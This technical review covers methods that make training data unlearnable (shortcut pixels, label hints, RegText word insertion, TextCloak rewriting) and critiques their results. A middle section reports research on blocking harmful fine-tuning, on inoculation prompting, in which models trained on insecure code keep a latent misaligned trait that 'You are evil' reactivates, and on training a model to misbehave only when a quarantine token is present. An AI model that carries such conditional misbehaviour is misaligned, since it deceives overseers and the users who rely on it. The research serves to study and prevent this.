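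The method in *One-Pixel Shortcut* comes closest to a label hint. It changes one pixel in each image, using the same position and colour throughout a class. It chooses the change that differs most, and most consistently, from the original images of the class. Training on the altered images cut ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56%, and that of a small vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, from 87.46% to 18.21%. The objects were still recognisable, since a network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, but training on the altered images did not produce a network that relied on them. When training accuracy first passed 90%, the parameters had moved much less from their starting values than with clean data, which is consistent with a quick fit to an easy feature.

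These test scores show that training went wrong, but not what the network learned instead. Researchers can test that more directly by adding one class's planted pattern to an image of another class and checking which class the network predicts. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, a network trained on clean images predicted the pattern's class about 10% of the time, which is chance. The rate was 48.97% for a network trained on images with error-minimizing noise and 72.43% for one trained on images with altered pixels.

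*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* ran the test on eight methods. Networks followed the swapped patterns 96.60% of the time for its own method and 99.52% for autoregressive noise, but only 17.71% for a variant of error-minimizing noise designed to withstand adversarial training. Networks trained on that variant also labelled only 20.02% of the clean training images correctly. They had apparently learned to respond only to the image and noise together.

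The alteration can be a blur instead of an added pattern. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, studied a method that blurs all the images of a class in the same way, so that networks link the blur to the label instead of learning useful features. A swap test for text would put "!" at the end of negative reviews and "@" at the end of positive ones.

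*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also proposes the broader explanation that unlearnable data makes deep networks behave more like linear models, which limits what they can represent. The paper tests for linearity indirectly with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack works well on a function that is nearly linear around an image, so the paper treats a large drop in accuracy as a sign of linearity.

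With 90% of the training images altered by the paper's own method, the smallest attack lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 20 points for a network trained on only the clean 10%. With half the images altered, all eight methods increased the drop by 10 to 25 points. With 10% altered, the difference was negligible. These results fit the linearization hypothesis, but they don't rule out another explanation: a network that relies on faint patterns would be easy to disrupt with other faint patterns even if it were not especially linear.

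### Why pretrained models resist

Nearly all these image networks started from random parameters. A pretrained image network already has features that describe objects, and a pretrained language model has features that describe a sentence's meaning. In the two-feature model, pretraining makes the meaning feature larger. If it grows from 0.5 to 2, the same size as the hint, each feature contributes half the margin. A model trained to 99% confidence would then give the correct label a 91% probability without the hint.

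In *When Priors Backfire*, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite error-minimizing noise in the training data. A ResNet-18 that started from random parameters reached only 16.42%. Accuracy fell steadily towards that level as the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time.

They also measured how far the parameters moved. Training on the altered images moved them little in the randomly initialized network. In the pretrained network, it moved them about as much as training on clean images did, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. The pretrained network learned something useful from its continued updates and did not settle into anything like Li and colleagues' unlearnable state.

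How much pretraining helps depends on what the network saw. The table gives the results for the same kind of noise on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random parameters | 16.42% |
| Pretrained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.33% |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 48.58% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 61.82% |

House numbers have little in common with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so features learned from them would be of limited use. ImageNet features were also of limited use for protected house numbers. An ImageNet network fine-tuned on them reached only 37.55% accuracy, compared with 90.96% on clean ones. But on CIFAR-100, the noise gave no real protection, with 55.53% accuracy against 55.73% for clean training.

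However, pretraining does not always stop a model from learning the shortcut. *One-Pixel Shortcut* reports that even a network pretrained on clean CIFAR-10 generalised badly after fine-tuning on the altered version. BERT, which is also pretrained, failed on clean reviews after training on label hints. A likely reason is that these shortcuts are stronger than error-minimizing noise, which changes each pixel only slightly. The altered pixel takes an extreme colour value, and a label hint is a complete symbol with its own embedding.

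Faint noise can also overcome pretraining if its maker optimises it for that purpose. *When Priors Backfire* introduces BAIT, which first updates a pretrained network on altered images with their true labels. It then adjusts the noise so that, when an image of one class carries the noise of another, the network predicts the noise's class. This in effect optimises the noise to pass the swap test. The published images still have their true labels and their own class's noise, but the noise can now override what the pretrained network recognises in the image.

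BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40%. Part of its strength came from choosing wrong labels in order, from the classes the network easily confuses with the true one to the least similar. Using only the easily confused classes left accuracy at 23.68%. Optimising ordinary error-minimizing noise against a pretrained network hardly helped, as accuracy stayed at 59.84%. BAIT worked because it made the noise compete with the image's content. A text version could search for words that change a pretrained model's prediction when placed in reviews of the opposite class, though readers might notice words that strong.

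### Using the effect to control what a model learns

Some trainers want to keep a model from learning certain things in their own data. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies the founding idea of unlearnable examples to this problem. When a company lets customers fine-tune a safety-trained language model, a few harmful examples can undo the safety training. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the model's output match the harmful examples during fine-tuning, which leaves little error to learn from.

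To arrange this, they add a small set of extra parameters, which they call security vectors. They freeze the language model and train only these parameters on harmful questions and answers, until the combined system gives harmful answers itself. They then refine them with a min-min procedure that they take from Huang and colleagues:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\theta_s} \mathcal{L}\big(f(X;\theta,\theta_s),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

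Here $\theta$ stands for the model's own parameters, $\theta_s$ for the security vectors, and $(X,Y)$ for a harmful question and its answer. The inner step runs several times for each outer step, so that the vectors keep working as the model changes.

During fine-tuning, the trainer switches the vectors on but keeps them frozen, so that only the model's own parameters change, and then switches them off afterwards. Vectors trained on 100 harmful examples prevented Llama-2-7B-Chat from learning harmful behaviour from 1,000 others. In the same training run, the model still learned to answer questions about 100 invented people in a set format, about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

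The vectors act as a label hint because they lower the loss in training and are absent when the model is used. Zhou and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' work on text but call their own direction "similar yet divergent", since they change the model rather than the data. Their test is more convincing than a gradient norm because they examined how the model answered harmful requests afterwards. But the test measures behaviour, and a model may have learned something that its behaviour doesn't show.

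That possibility is real in a related technique, inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction calling for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when using the model. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned from examples of insecure computer code, which can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. During training, the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) was "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

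Without a system prompt, the trained models very rarely behaved badly, but they had still learned the trait. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree.

Inoculation prompts resemble label hints only in part. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) attributes the prompts' effect to associations the model already has. An instruction to be evil accounts for the bad behaviour in the examples, so training does less to make the model bad in general. Prompts with no relevant meaning do not work, whereas a label hint can be any symbol because it only has to appear with one class and not the others. An inoculation prompt appears with all the examples of the unwanted behaviour, so it doesn't help the model tell one answer from another.

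O'Brien and colleagues invented a meaningless token for a "quarantine" context and tried to give it the necessary associations by training a 120-billion-parameter language model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in that context. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompt but had not seen the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

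The new method reduced risky advice less than ordinary inoculation prompting did, and it did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts also increased misalignment outside the quarantine context, where the token was absent.

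## Choosing shortcut words by corpus statistics: RegText

Li and colleagues' search took hours and needed gradients from a network, yet most of its effect came from giving each class a few words that the other classes did not receive. Java and colleagues find such words by counting. Their method, RegText, measures how strongly each word in a dataset is associated with each label, then inserts the highest-ranked words into the texts. It needs no model, and it leaves the original wording intact because it adds words instead of replacing them.

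In one RegText example, a sports report gains the word "piston" twice, so that Bernie Ecclestone launches "a stinging attack piston on Silverstone". A world-news report gains "karzai" and a technology report gains "mozilla". A negative film review gains "boll" and a positive one gains "edie". "Boll" probably comes from Uwe Boll, a director whose films had notoriously bad reviews, which would make it the same kind of word as "Seagal" in Wang and Culotta's study.

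### Pointwise mutual information

The ranking starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

PMI is 0 when a word and a label are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than expected by chance. With two equally common labels, a word found only in positive reviews has a PMI of $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ with the positive label. If 60% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews, its PMI is about 0.26. Averaging PMI over all word-label pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, gives the mutual information described earlier.

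Like mutual information, PMI overrates words that occur only once. A common remedy is to raise the joint probability $p(w,y)$ to a power $k$, which favours words that occur more often. Java and colleagues do this, then subtract a penalty for frequency:

$$\text{score}(w,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)} - \lambda \log_2(1+F_w) = \log_2 \frac{N^2\, p(w,y)^k}{F_w F_y (1+F_w)^\lambda}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the dataset, $F_w$ is how often the word occurs, $F_y$ is the corresponding count for the label, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. All experiments use $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$.

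In the formula, PMI should discard words unrelated to the label, such as "movie". The penalty should discard words that express a real opinion, such as "good", on the assumption that they are more common than shortcut words such as the director's name "Nolan". Shahid's summary of the research, *How to Take Back Control of Your Data*, describes the desired words as rare and strongly associated with one class.

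### What the formula rewards

With these settings, the formula does not favour rare words. Suppose a word occurs $F$ times and a share $q$ of those occurrences is in class $y$. Then $p(w,y) = qF/N$, and substituting this into the score gives

$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{1}{N F_y} + \log_2 \left[ q^3 \left(\frac{F}{1+F}\right)^2 \right]$$

The first term is the same for every word in a class, so only the expression in square brackets affects the ranking.

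| Occurrences $F$ | Share in the class $q$ | $q^3(F/(1+F))^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.51 |
| 400 | 95% | 0.85 |
| 400 | 100% | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.125 |

Raising the joint probability to the third power contributes a factor of $F^2$ to the score, and the penalty divides by $(1+F)^2$, so the two almost cancel. The net effect slightly favours common words. A word seen 400 times, with 95% of its occurrences in one class, outranks a word seen ten times and always in that class. Words that belong most exclusively to one class therefore rank highest, while words seen only once or twice rank well down the list. With $\lambda = 3$, a word that occurs twice would rank highest among those found only in one class.

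The formula is the same in the 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. It usually excludes "good" because the word also appears in negative reviews, not because it is common. An opinion word found almost only in one class can still rank highly. One word inserted into a negative review is "inedible", which would count as genuine under Java and colleagues' own distinction.

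### Inserting the words

The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Remove punctuation and very common words such as "the", rank the remaining words, and keep the top $N_w$ for each class.
2. Leave a text unchanged if it has no more than $w_{\min}$ words.
3. For a longer text, multiply its number of words by a rate $t$, round down, and cap the result at $w_{\max}$. This is the number of insertions.
4. Choose that many random positions and put a randomly chosen word from the list at each one.

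The algorithm as printed draws words from a single ranked list and does not use the label. But the stated settings are one word per class for AG-News and IMDb and ten per class for Natural Instructions Polarity, and the published examples are consistent with a separate list for each class. With one word per class, RegText amounts to repeating a label hint at several places in a text. Token concentration is then 1, and it falls to about 0.5 with ten equally likely words per class.

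The stated insertion rate cannot be right. Java and colleagues give the rate as $t = 0.01$ and set both $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ to 10. At that rate, a text under 100 words would gain no words, and most AG-News articles are that short. Yet each of their six examples gains two words, though they are only 21 to 57 words long. Those examples fit a rate of about 10% for AG-News and IMDb and about 5% for Polarity. The reported overlap between original and altered texts also suggests a rate above 1%. If that score, 0.959 on AG-News, is the usual F-measure, the average article gained three or four words. Rerunning the method with the printed setting would probably barely change AG-News.

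RegText is much faster than Li and colleagues' search. It altered 18,126 texts in 27 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, whereas the search took hours for far fewer. However, RegText needs a labelled dataset for its word counts, so someone who posts a single review could use it only if somebody else published the word list. It also splits text at spaces, which doesn't work for Chinese or Japanese.

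### Do rare words have larger gradients?

Java and colleagues justify their preference for rare words with an argument about gradients. In information theory, an event with probability $P$ carries $-\log P$ of information, so a rare word carries more than a common one. They propose that a word's total gradient, added up over all its occurrences in training, is proportional to this quantity:

$$\phi(E_i) = \Big\| \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \nabla E_{i,j}^{t} \Big\| \approx -c \log\frac{f_i}{N}$$

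Here $E_i$ is the word's embedding, $f_i$ is its frequency, $c$ is a positive constant, and the sums run over training epochs and occurrences. Java and colleagues conclude that the total gradient falls to zero as a word becomes very frequent. Their preprint presents this as a derivation, while the conference version calls the proportionality a hypothesis.

The limit doesn't follow even if the hypothesis is true. A word that makes up 1% of a corpus carries 6.6 bits of information per occurrence, however large the corpus grows. The preprint gets zero by assuming that the word's count grows faster than the total number of words, which can't continue because the total includes that word. The quantity $-\log P$ also ignores the label. A rare word that is equally common in positive and negative reviews carries a lot of information in this sense but doesn't help classify them.

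The paper's evidence is that more frequent words had smaller total gradients in an LSTM trained on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter texts. Gradients that cancel each other could produce that pattern. Early in training, occurrences in positive and negative texts push a word's embedding in roughly opposite directions, so the total depends on the difference between the two counts. A word that occurs 5,050 times in positive texts and 4,950 times in negative ones has about the same total as a word that occurs 100 times in positive texts only. But RegText selects words tied to one class, and their totals should grow with frequency.

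Research on embeddings supports this. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, point out that a word's embedding receives a gradient only when the word appears in the current batch. They show that the expected sum of squared gradients has an upper limit proportional to the word's frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}\|\nabla_{e_v}\mathcal{L}_s\|^2\Big] \le \tau f_v B T G^2$$

where $\tau$ is the number of training steps, $f_v$ the token's share of the text, $BT$ the number of tokens per batch, and $G$ a bound on the size of each gradient. In their example of a model trained on 200 billion tokens, the rarest token would appear about 1,660 times and the most common ones about 1.66 billion times. In a 1-billion-parameter language model, the embeddings of rare tokens were smaller than those of common ones and shrank as training continued.

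*STRATA* (2020) found the same in models of computer code. The embeddings of frequent tokens moved more during training, while 90% of the embeddings hardly changed from their random starting values. The optimizer also complicates the comparison, because Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. According to *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), this strongly suppresses the update after a rare token appears. That result is for next-token prediction rather than text classification, but it shows that a large gradient does not always produce a large change in the model.

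The argument that frequent words have almost no influence on training also conflicts with how RegText works. RegText puts "boll" into about 11,000 negative IMDb reviews, which makes it a frequent word, so by this argument it should have almost no influence either. A better explanation of its effect, which also applies to label hints, is that the word is frequent and occurs almost exclusively in one class.

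### Results on six language models

Java and colleagues tested RegText on six language models from 2024. They used the base and "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion), along with Microsoft's Phi-3-medium (14 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The Instruct versions are trained to follow instructions. The table gives each model's zero-shot accuracy, which is its accuracy before any fine-tuning on the task, and how that accuracy changed after fine-tuning on clean or altered data. Polarity is scored by exact match, so the model has to produce the label's exact wording.

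| Dataset and model | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Change after clean data (points) | Change after RegText data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IMDb** | | | |
| Phi-3-medium | 93.80 | +2.20 | −5.80 |
| Mistral | 87.53 | +9.47 | −3.53 |
| Mistral Instruct | 94.70 | +2.30 | −20.70 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72.93 | +23.79 | +9.08 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 87.60 | +9.40 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.57 | +6.22 | −4.10 |
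| **AG-News** | | | |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.73 | +12.27 | −10.73 |
| Mistral | 63.97 | +28.03 | −10.97 |
| Mistral Instruct | 81.97 | +8.03 | −9.97 |
| Llama 3.1 | 34.47 | +56.53 | +3.53 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 39.03 | +40.97 | +4.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.89 | +20.13 | +5.61 |
| **Polarity** | | | |
| Phi-3-medium | 30.22 | +35.39 | +26.72 |
| Mistral | 15.44 | +50.62 | +42.50 |
| Mistral Instruct | 49.94 | +15.17 | +7.14 |
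| Llama 3.1 | 33.36 | +31.30 | +12.51 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 58.56 | +7.27 | −7.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.74 | +8.35 | +4.22 |

Models fine-tuned on altered data were less accurate than those fine-tuned on clean data in all 18 cases, by an average of 13 points on IMDb, 31 on AG-News and 10 on Polarity. In nine cases the model was less accurate than before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the altered training data was still at or near 100% on IMDb and AG-News and at least 91% on Polarity, so training accuracy would not reveal the failure.

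Models trained on the altered IMDb reviews still classified between 74% and 88% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They could already judge sentiment before this training, and the planted words only partly displaced that ability.

Protection was weakest on Polarity. Mistral still made 84% of the gain it would have made with clean data, rising from 15.44% to 57.94%. Its starting score was far below chance for two labels, so it must often have failed to answer with a permitted label. Altered examples teach the answer format as well as clean ones do, which probably explains much of the gain.

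Java and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are more vulnerable, because the change from zero-shot accuracy was worse for the Instruct version than for the base version in four of six comparisons. But the Instruct versions usually had higher zero-shot accuracy, so they had less to gain. Compared with clean fine-tuning, training on altered data lowered accuracy less for the Instruct version in five of the six comparisons. On AG-News, for example, it lowered accuracy by 53 points for the base version of Llama and 36 points for the Instruct version.

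Some figures are also uncertain. A detailed table in the same paper gives Llama's accuracy on Polarity after RegText as 40.92%, about 5 points below the figure implied by the main results. Java and colleagues warn that their results depend strongly on the random seed, which determines where the words go.

### An uneven comparison with error-minimizing substitutions

RegText's apparent easy win over Li and colleagues' error-minimizing substitutions may be due to how much of the training data each method altered. On IMDb, models trained with the substitutions improved about as much as models trained on clean data. But the search for substitutions was so slow that Java and colleagues applied it to only 500 of 22,500 IMDb reviews (about 2%) and 3,200 of 96,000 AG-News articles (about 3%), leaving the rest clean. RegText altered nearly all of the training data, if its insertion rate was as high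 as the examples suggest. Label hints failed to stop learning on SST-2 even at 95% coverage, so no shortcut would be likely to do much at 3%.

The comparison is somewhat fairer on Polarity, where 4,000 of 8,778 texts (46%) had substitutions. These substitutions reduced accuracy by 1 to 5 points relative to clean training, compared with 4 to 19 points for RegText. More than half the texts were still clean, so this doesn't show which method would work better at equal coverage. Swaps chosen to raise the loss were also applied to only part of the data. They limited Llama's gain on Polarity to 16.75 points, not far from RegText's 12.51.

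One result contradicts the paper's statement that the older method never reduced test accuracy. When that method made substitutions in 3% of AG-News, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.21%, which is 5.68 points below its zero-shot accuracy and 11 points below its score after RegText. Because this result is so unlike the others, it may reflect a faulty training run rather than unusually effective substitutions.

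### Random words and other settings

To test the ranking itself, Java and colleagues put randomly selected vocabulary words in the same positions.

| Llama 3.1 on Polarity | Change after clean data | Random words | RegText words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +31.30 | +20.25 | +12.51 |
| Instruct | +7.27 | +2.86 | −7.53 |

Random words produced 59% of RegText's effect on the base version and 30% of its effect on the Instruct version. The paper does not state whether each class had its own random words. If both classes drew from the same words, the comparison would show that a link to the label matters, as the work on label hints had already found. It would not show that RegText's ranking finds better words than an arbitrary choice for each class.

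The original counts may not matter much. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in each class of IMDb, and an owner inserts it once into each of 11,000 negative reviews. More than 99% of its occurrences are then in negative reviews, even though RegText would have ranked it near the bottom. A word such as "karzai" might still have an advantage because a pretrained model already associates it with world news. Testing this would require inserting one arbitrary word per class and comparing the results with those from RegText's words.

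Java and colleagues also varied four settings on Polarity:

- The LoRA rank, which controls how many parameters fine-tuning can change, made little difference to the conclusion. At ranks of 8, 16, 32 and 64, altered data gave lower accuracy than clean data.
- Using 1, 10, 50 or 100 different words kept accuracy below the zero-shot level. More words make the pattern harder to spot, so this helps an owner who wants to hide it.
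- Raising the maximum number of insertions from 5 to 10 and then 15 per text lowered accuracy further.
- Changing the minimum length varied the share of altered texts from 80% to 100%. Accuracy stayed below the zero-shot level throughout and was lowest at 100%.

The paper names the base version of Llama for these tests, but in the main results that version scores above its zero-shot accuracy, so the plots probably show the Instruct version. The result at 80% coverage is stronger than Li and colleagues' result for label hints on SST-2, where the altered reviews did no harm. This may be partly because the unaltered Polarity texts were all very short. A model could learn to classify short texts by their meaning and still rely on the planted words in longer ones.

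### How visible the insertions are

Java and colleagues describe the insertions as imperceptible, based on four automatic measures.

| Measure | IMDb | AG-News | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (overlap in wording, maximum 1) | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.980 |
| Semantic similarity (maximum 1) | 0.886 | 0.899 | 0.918 |
| Grammatical errors | 15.9% | 1.63% | 4.14% |
| Logical consistency | 94.94% | 94.43% | 98.47% |

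These scores show that the original content is mostly intact, but they don't show that a reader would overlook the added words. ROUGE will be high for any method that deletes nothing and adds only a few words. Logical consistency is the share of altered sentences that another language model judged to imply the original or to be neutral towards it, so a sentence fails only if the model judges that it contradicts the original. The low error rate on AG-News mainly shows how little the grammar checker caught, since a stray "piston" in the middle of a sentence is ungrammatical. A human reader would probably notice the word, especially if it appeared more than once.

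### What Mistral still learned

Zero-shot accuracy shows whether fine-tuning helped overall, but not what a particular task's altered examples contributed. To measure that contribution, Zhang and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral on RegText's Polarity data for ten epochs in 2026. They compared its accuracy on three of the tasks with that of models trained only on the altered data from the other tasks.

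| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 89.20% | 99.20% | 93.89% |
| Trained on RegText data | 78.80% | 87.60% | 76.08% |
| Never trained on the task | 69.30% | 88.00% | 66.07% |

RegText cut accuracy by 10 to 18 points. On the second task, training on the altered examples did not improve the model's score. On the first and last tasks, it raised accuracy by about 10 points, which is roughly half the gain from clean training on the first task and a third on the last. Some of that improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than the texts' meaning, but the examples were clearly useful for training.

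Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the three tasks from the trained model by machine unlearning. They used further fine-tuning on the retained data, gradient ascent (which reverses the usual training step on the data to be forgotten) and negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from given answers. All three methods raised accuracy on the second and third tasks. Accuracy on the third rose from 76.08% to between 79.58% and 80.68%. Unlearning may have weakened the model's reliance on the planted words, so that it relied more on the meaning of the texts.

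On the first task, accuracy fell to 75.60% after further fine-tuning, but small adjustments to the model's parameters restored it. If an owner demands the removal of protected text used in training, the trainer could therefore end up with a better model.

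## Text without class labels: instruction and reasoning data

Label hints, error-minimizing substitutions and RegText all tie a word to a class, which works because each class contains hundreds or thousands of texts. Much of the data people now use to fine-tune language models has no classes. An example may pair a maths problem with its solution, or an instruction with a paragraph that carries it out, and few answers are alike.

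### What one word can give away

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Its loss on an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the sum of its losses on the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A planted word can lower this loss only by as much as it reveals about the answer. A word that the owner picks from a list of four carries at most 2 bits of information, so it can lower the expected loss by at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. That is the entire loss of an untrained classifier with four equally common news categories. But if a model's loss on a 100-token answer averages 0.5 per token, the total is 50, and the planted word removes less than 3% of it. The remaining loss still produces gradients, and the model has to use the original text to reduce it.

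A longer list of words doesn't solve the problem. If each of 1,200 answers had its own word, that word would identify the answer completely but would be useless on any other text, like the unique words in the invented dataset.

An owner can still plant words in some tasks that have no class labels. If the answer appears in the input, as in SQuAD, an answer hint can mark it. In a multiple-choice test, the owner could put one word in every question whose answer is A and another in every question whose answer is B, so that the option letters act as classes.

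### Word-level methods on six tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared older methods with their own, TextCloak, on six tasks. Four are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge (school science), MedQA (medical exams), MMLU-Pro (many subjects, with up to ten options) and RACE (reading comprehension). The other two are MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 100 examples for HumanEval and about 1,200 for each of the other tasks. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on clean test data.

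| Task | Before training | Clean data | Word substitution | RegText | Random tokens appended | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 37.7 |
| MedQA | 63.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 | 41.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 39.9 |
| RACE | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 83.8 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
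| HumanEval | 74.0 | 80.2 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 51.7 |

Word substitution lowered average accuracy by 1.9 points, and RegText lowered it by 1.8. Appending five random tokens to each input lowered it by 2.7, so carefully chosen words worked no better than random tokens. The small advantage of random tokens comes from HumanEval, which has only 32 test problems. On the other five tasks, random tokens and RegText both lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points.

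This is good evidence that the existing methods don't work unchanged in this setting. It is weaker evidence that label-correlated words fail on multiple-choice tasks, because Zhao and colleagues say only that they adapted the older methods. A version that gave each option letter its own word might do much better.

### How TextCloak works

TextCloak uses one language model to rewrite the training inputs and another to measure directly how much the rewritten versions harm performance on clean text. The older methods instead lower the training loss, which is intended to make the model fail on clean text.

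The rewriter starts as Llama-3-8B. It may change the wording of a question and add short cues about how to approach it, but the answer and any multiple-choice options must stay the same. Its training repeats these steps:

1. The rewriter produces four versions of a small batch of examples.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of a surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, takes one fine-tuning step on the batch.
3. The program measures the surrogate's loss on eight clean examples (four for HumanEval).
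4. The rewriter receives a higher reward for versions that leave the surrogate with a higher loss, minus penalties for changing the meaning or writing unnaturally.
5. An update makes the better-rewarded versions more likely.

The reward for version $k$ is

$$r_k = S_{\text{deg}} + \min(S_{\text{sem}} - 0.9,\, 0) + \min(S_{\text{nat}} - 0.9,\, 0)$$

Here $S_{\text{deg}}$ is the surrogate's clean loss after training on the rewritten batch minus its clean loss after training on the original. $S_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten texts, and $S_{\text{nat}}$ falls below 1 when a small language model predicts the rewritten text less well than the original. Both scores have a maximum of 1 and are penalized only below 0.9.

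The update depends on how each reward compares with the others in its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{\text{standard deviation of the four rewards}}$$

Suppose the four versions raise the loss by 0.010, 0.006, 0.004 and 0, and all meet the limits. Their values of $A_k$ are then 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, so even tiny differences in loss give the rewriter a clear signal. If the most damaging version has a similarity of only 0.88, a penalty of 0.02 lowers its reward from 0.010 to −0.010. Its $A_k$ becomes −1.62, the lowest of the four, and the update makes the rewriter less likely to produce that version.

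Training the rewriter took about 1.5 to 20 hours on one data-centre graphics card, depending on the task. The trained rewriter could then protect a whole training set in under ten minutes. Like Li and colleagues' original search, the method needs clean labelled data.

TextCloak's output is readable. Human and AI raters scored 20 examples per dataset from 1 to 3 for how useful they were to a person. The average scores were 2.91 for TextCloak, 2.99 for the originals and 1.65 for word substitution. In one MATH problem, TextCloak inserted "After locating the other endpoint". This phrase names a step in the solution without giving away the answer, though Zhao and colleagues call it a shortcut.

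### Large effects on two tasks

TextCloak reduced accuracy by 17.7 points on average, but three-quarters of the total drop came from two datasets, ARC-Challenge (54.2 points) and MedQA (26.1 points). On both, the model ended well below its accuracy before training.

The effect was small on the two tasks without answer options, which most need a new method. On MATH, the model trained on protected problems still made 78% of the gain that clean problems gave it. It scored 34.5%, compared with 35.3% for RegText, a difference smaller than the standard deviations between training runs (1.4 and 1.3 points). On HumanEval, TextCloak's result was about one percentage point below that of random tokens. The strongest results came from questions with a fixed list of options, although Zhao and colleagues present the method as an extension to open-ended generation.

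The main table also tests TextCloak on Qwen3-8B, the model that served as the surrogate, so the tests on other models matter more.

### Other models

Zhao and colleagues tested the protected text on four other models for each task. TextCloak produced or tied for the lowest score in 20 of the 24 cases. For example, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 67.5% to 40.1% on MedQA, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 86.2% to 57.2% on ARC-Challenge.

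Some of the other results are hard to explain. On ARC-Challenge, random tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 51.2%, while TextCloak lowered it only to 59.7%. Random tokens also cut Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, but had little effect on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Methods meant to prevent learning often improved Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Word substitution raised its score from 26.3% to 46.6% on MMLU-Pro and from 66.9% to 83.1% on RACE.

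The scores before fine-tuning suggest a reason. Phi-4 started below chance on ARC-Challenge, at 18.6%, as Mistral did on Polarity, so fine-tuning probably raised its score mainly by teaching the answer format. After training on TextCloak's version, Phi-4 still scored only 19.0%. The rewritten text may have kept it from learning that format, in which case the score would be weak evidence about whether it had learned any science.

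The HumanEval figures in these tests are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each comes from a single run on 32 problems. On that task, TextCloak beat RegText by one problem with Qwen3-4B.

TextCloak also lowered accuracy under several other fine-tuning methods. It worked best against soft prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of added embeddings, and least well against full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's parameters.

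### Which part of the reward does the damage

Zhao and colleagues retrained the rewriter with parts of its reward removed.

| Version of the rewriter | ARC-Challenge | MATH | MedQA | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.7% | 34.5% | 41.2% | 0.96 |
| No reward for damage | 74.4% | 35.3% | 47.0% | 0.96 |
| Reward for damage only | 89.6% | 37.6% | 63.6% | 0.12 |
| No training | 81.8% | 36.3% | 64.7% | 0.91 |

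The full method scores 42.7% on ARC-Challenge here and 37.7% in the main results. The difference is less than the standard deviation between runs, which is 6.9 points.

Rewarding the rewriter for damaging the model makes a large difference on ARC-Challenge but a much smaller one on MedQA. On MedQA, a rewriter rewarded only for fluency and closeness to the original still lowered accuracy by 20.3 points, compared with 26.1 points for the full method. Something about the rewritten MedQA questions therefore harms the model even without the reward for damage.

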